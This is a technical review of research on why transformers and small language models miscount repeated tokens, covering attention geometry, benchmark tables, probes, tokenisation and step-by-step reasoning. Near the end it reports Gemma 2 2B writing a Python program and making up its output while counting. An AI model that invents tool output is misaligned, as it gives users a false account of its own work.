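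If tokens represent numbers on a continuous scale and their embeddings lie on a straight line, the attention score for a given query is a linear function of the other token's number, so it is highest at one end of the scale and not at the matching number. Layer normalisation can bend the line into an arc, on which each vector has its largest dot product with itself.

The absolute error of both versions stayed flat as T grew. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that crowding alone limits these networks, because random vectors also get closer together as their number grows. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because counts shrink as T grows, so a constant error becomes a larger share of the count.

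### Small language models that must answer with one number

Yehudai and colleagues also tested four pretrained language models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (3 billion), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Phi 3.5 Mini. Their introduction also mentions Gemini models, but the results include none. The researchers gave each model an array of numbers and its length, and asked it to reply with only the number of times a particular number appeared. The arrays had 2, 4 or 8 distinct values and 5 to 30 entries, with ten random arrays for each combination.

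The errors of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 rose sharply with the length of the array. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did much better, although their errors also rose with length, especially with more distinct values. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the better results to Qwen's training on code and mathematics and Phi's training on synthetic data. This explanation is plausible, but the four models differ in many other ways, and no experiment isolated the effect of the training data.

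The test does not support their theory about vocabulary size, although they also take the rising errors as evidence for it. All four models have at least 2,000 embedding dimensions, far more than an array of eight distinct values would fill. Each point also averages only ten arrays, so one badly wrong answer can move it considerably.

Behrens and colleagues ran a similar test on two older models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used lists of ten letters, months or animals and asked how often an item appeared, referring to it either by name or by its position in the list. Both models did better when the prompt named the item. When it gave a position, the models mostly answered 3. They were rarely right about counts above 5, and their accuracy depended on the type of item.

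### Ten apples and one banana

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, ran a more controlled version. The prompt asks how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten words and allows only an integer as the answer. In one version all ten words are "apple", and in another a "banana" replaces the fifth. A third prompt asks for the number of words in a list of ten different words. The table gives the models' answers, with the correct ones in bold:

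| Model | Ten apples, spaces (10) | Ten apples, commas (10) | Nine apples and a banana, spaces (9) | Ten different words, spaces (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | **10** |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | **10** | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | **10** | 6 | **10** |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | **10** | **10** | 10 | **10** |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | **10** | **10** | 8 | **10** |

Each model always picks its most likely next token, so repeated runs give the same answer and each cell is a single observation.

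Only the list with the banana tests whether a model can count how often a token occurs, because in the other lists the count equals the length of the list. All five models got it wrong. Qwen 2.5 3B answered 10, the length of the list, so it may have answered correctly for ten apples without comparing words. With commas between the words, Llama 3.2 3B answered both apple questions correctly.

The models' counts depend on which token is repeated, whereas pure relation-based counting would treat all tokens alike. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", but 10 for ten copies of the digit 1 or 0, and 9 for ten copies of the digit 7. An inventory could count some tokens correctly and others incorrectly, since each token has its own neuron. But separate counters are unlikely to all be off by the same amount for five unrelated tokens.

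Venkatesh traced the answer 8 to one feed-forward block late in the network. He projected the intermediate states through the output layer, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which number scored highest at each stage. For every list length tested, from 8 to 15, the highest-scoring number was 12 before the block and 8 after it. In the feed-forward layer of an inventory-based solution, by contrast, the active neuron's value rises with the count.

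Removing the block's output did not correct the model's answers. For lists of 12 and 15 words the answer changed from 8 to 16, and for lists of 9 to 11 words it remained 8. The block contributes to the error, but the rest of the network does not compute the right answer on its own.

### When the count is readable but the answer is wrong

Venkatesh nevertheless argues that these models represent the correct count. He trained linear probes, simple regressions that predict a quantity from a network's internal state, and recovered the number of repeated words almost perfectly from the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B onwards. But each list in this experiment contained copies of a single word, so the count was also the length of the list. The probes could have been predicting length, which a model with positional information can track without comparing tokens.

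Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) studied list length directly in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, using seven models with up to 72 billion parameters. On lists of 3 to 15 common words, accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 89% for Qwen 2.5 72B. The models also made different kinds of errors. Qwen 2.5 32B was right about every list of ten common words but only 5% of the lists of eleven, because it tended to replace odd lengths with a nearby even number. Llama 3.1 70B usually answered too low. When a model answered incorrectly, a probe recovered the true length in 85% to 96% of cases.

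In one of their controls, a probe trained on Qwen 2.5 32B with lists of 3 to 10 words predicted a length of about 10 for every longer list. In the constructions that use raw attention scores or uniform mixing, each extra occurrence moves the mixed token the same distance in a fixed direction, so a probe trained on low counts should extrapolate to higher ones. Qwen apparently represents length differently, at least along the directions the probe used.

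Counting errors could arise in the output layer. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that models represent the count in a direction that is poorly aligned with the output weights for digits. Retraining only those weights gave 60.7% to 100% accuracy across four tasks when the model had to choose a single digit. In free text generation, the same retraining gave 0%, whereas a small adjustment to the query and value matrices in attention gave about 83%. This suggests that the output weights are not the only problem.

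### Tokenisation

Tokenisation cannot explain Venkatesh's results, because every word in his apple lists was exactly one token. It is a common explanation for counting errors because language models process tokens rather than words or letters, and a rare word may consist of several tokens.

Ait Hou and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the common words with random strings, which have about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models became more accurate, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Random strings are also easier to tell apart than common words, so this does not show that splitting items into several tokens is harmless, but the lists with more tokens were not harder to count. Neither study tested counting letters within a word, where the model has no separate token for each letter.

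### Attention to every match

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied attention during counting in recent models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4. They hid up to 20 short records in a passage and asked how many it contained. When the models had to answer immediately, median accuracy across twelve groups of models fell from 100% with 3 records to 30% with 10 and 0% with 20, even though the passage was only about 1,000 tokens long.

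Just before Qwen3-8B answers, a set of its attention heads spreads its weight over most of the records. Switching off 32 of these heads changed the answer by 54.5% of the true count on average, compared with 4.0% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Selecting all the matches at once loosely resembles the comparison step of relation-based counting, but the records are whole sentences of one kind, not copies of one token.

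The states at the records also carry a running count, as a causal mask allows. This count is noisy. In passages with ten records, a simple classifier could identify a record's number from its state only 46% of the time. Higher counts were harder to tell apart because their average states were closer together, much like the start token's weights in the small networks with softmax.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a study of how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line so that it can break the line in the right place. This number goes up with every character, whichever character it is, so the model doesn't need to check whether two tokens match. The study is therefore evidence about how a model can represent a quantity, but not about relation-based or inventory-based counting of token frequencies.

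### Writing out the steps

*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) suggests why a model may count poorly when it must answer immediately. A transformer can update an internal counter only when it passes information from one layer to the next, so its depth limits the number of counting steps. This limit applies to counting one item at a time. Both algorithms for the histogram task avoid it because a single attention layer adds up all the matches in parallel.

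A model that writes out its reasoning can count one item at a time, because each new token gives it another pass through all its layers. Shan and colleagues found that such reasoning improved accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all counts and passage lengths up to 20,000 tokens. With reasoning, the attention heads attended mainly to one record at a time, and the classifier identified the running count in 98% of cases, up from 46%. Errors can still accumulate. If each step fails independently 2% of the time, a model counts 20 records correctly about 67% of the time.

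When Ait Hou and colleagues had three models list the items before giving the total, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. But a model trained to reason can still do poorly. A version of Qwen 32B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got only 45% of the common-word lists right when the prompt asked for a single integer.

Small models can also make mistakes while writing out a count. When Yehudai and colleagues let Gemma 2 2B reason step by step, its error still grew with the length of the array. Sometimes it wrote a Python program and made up the output. In another case it went through an array of 20 numbers one by one, inserted a 2 that was not there, and reported seven 2s instead of six.
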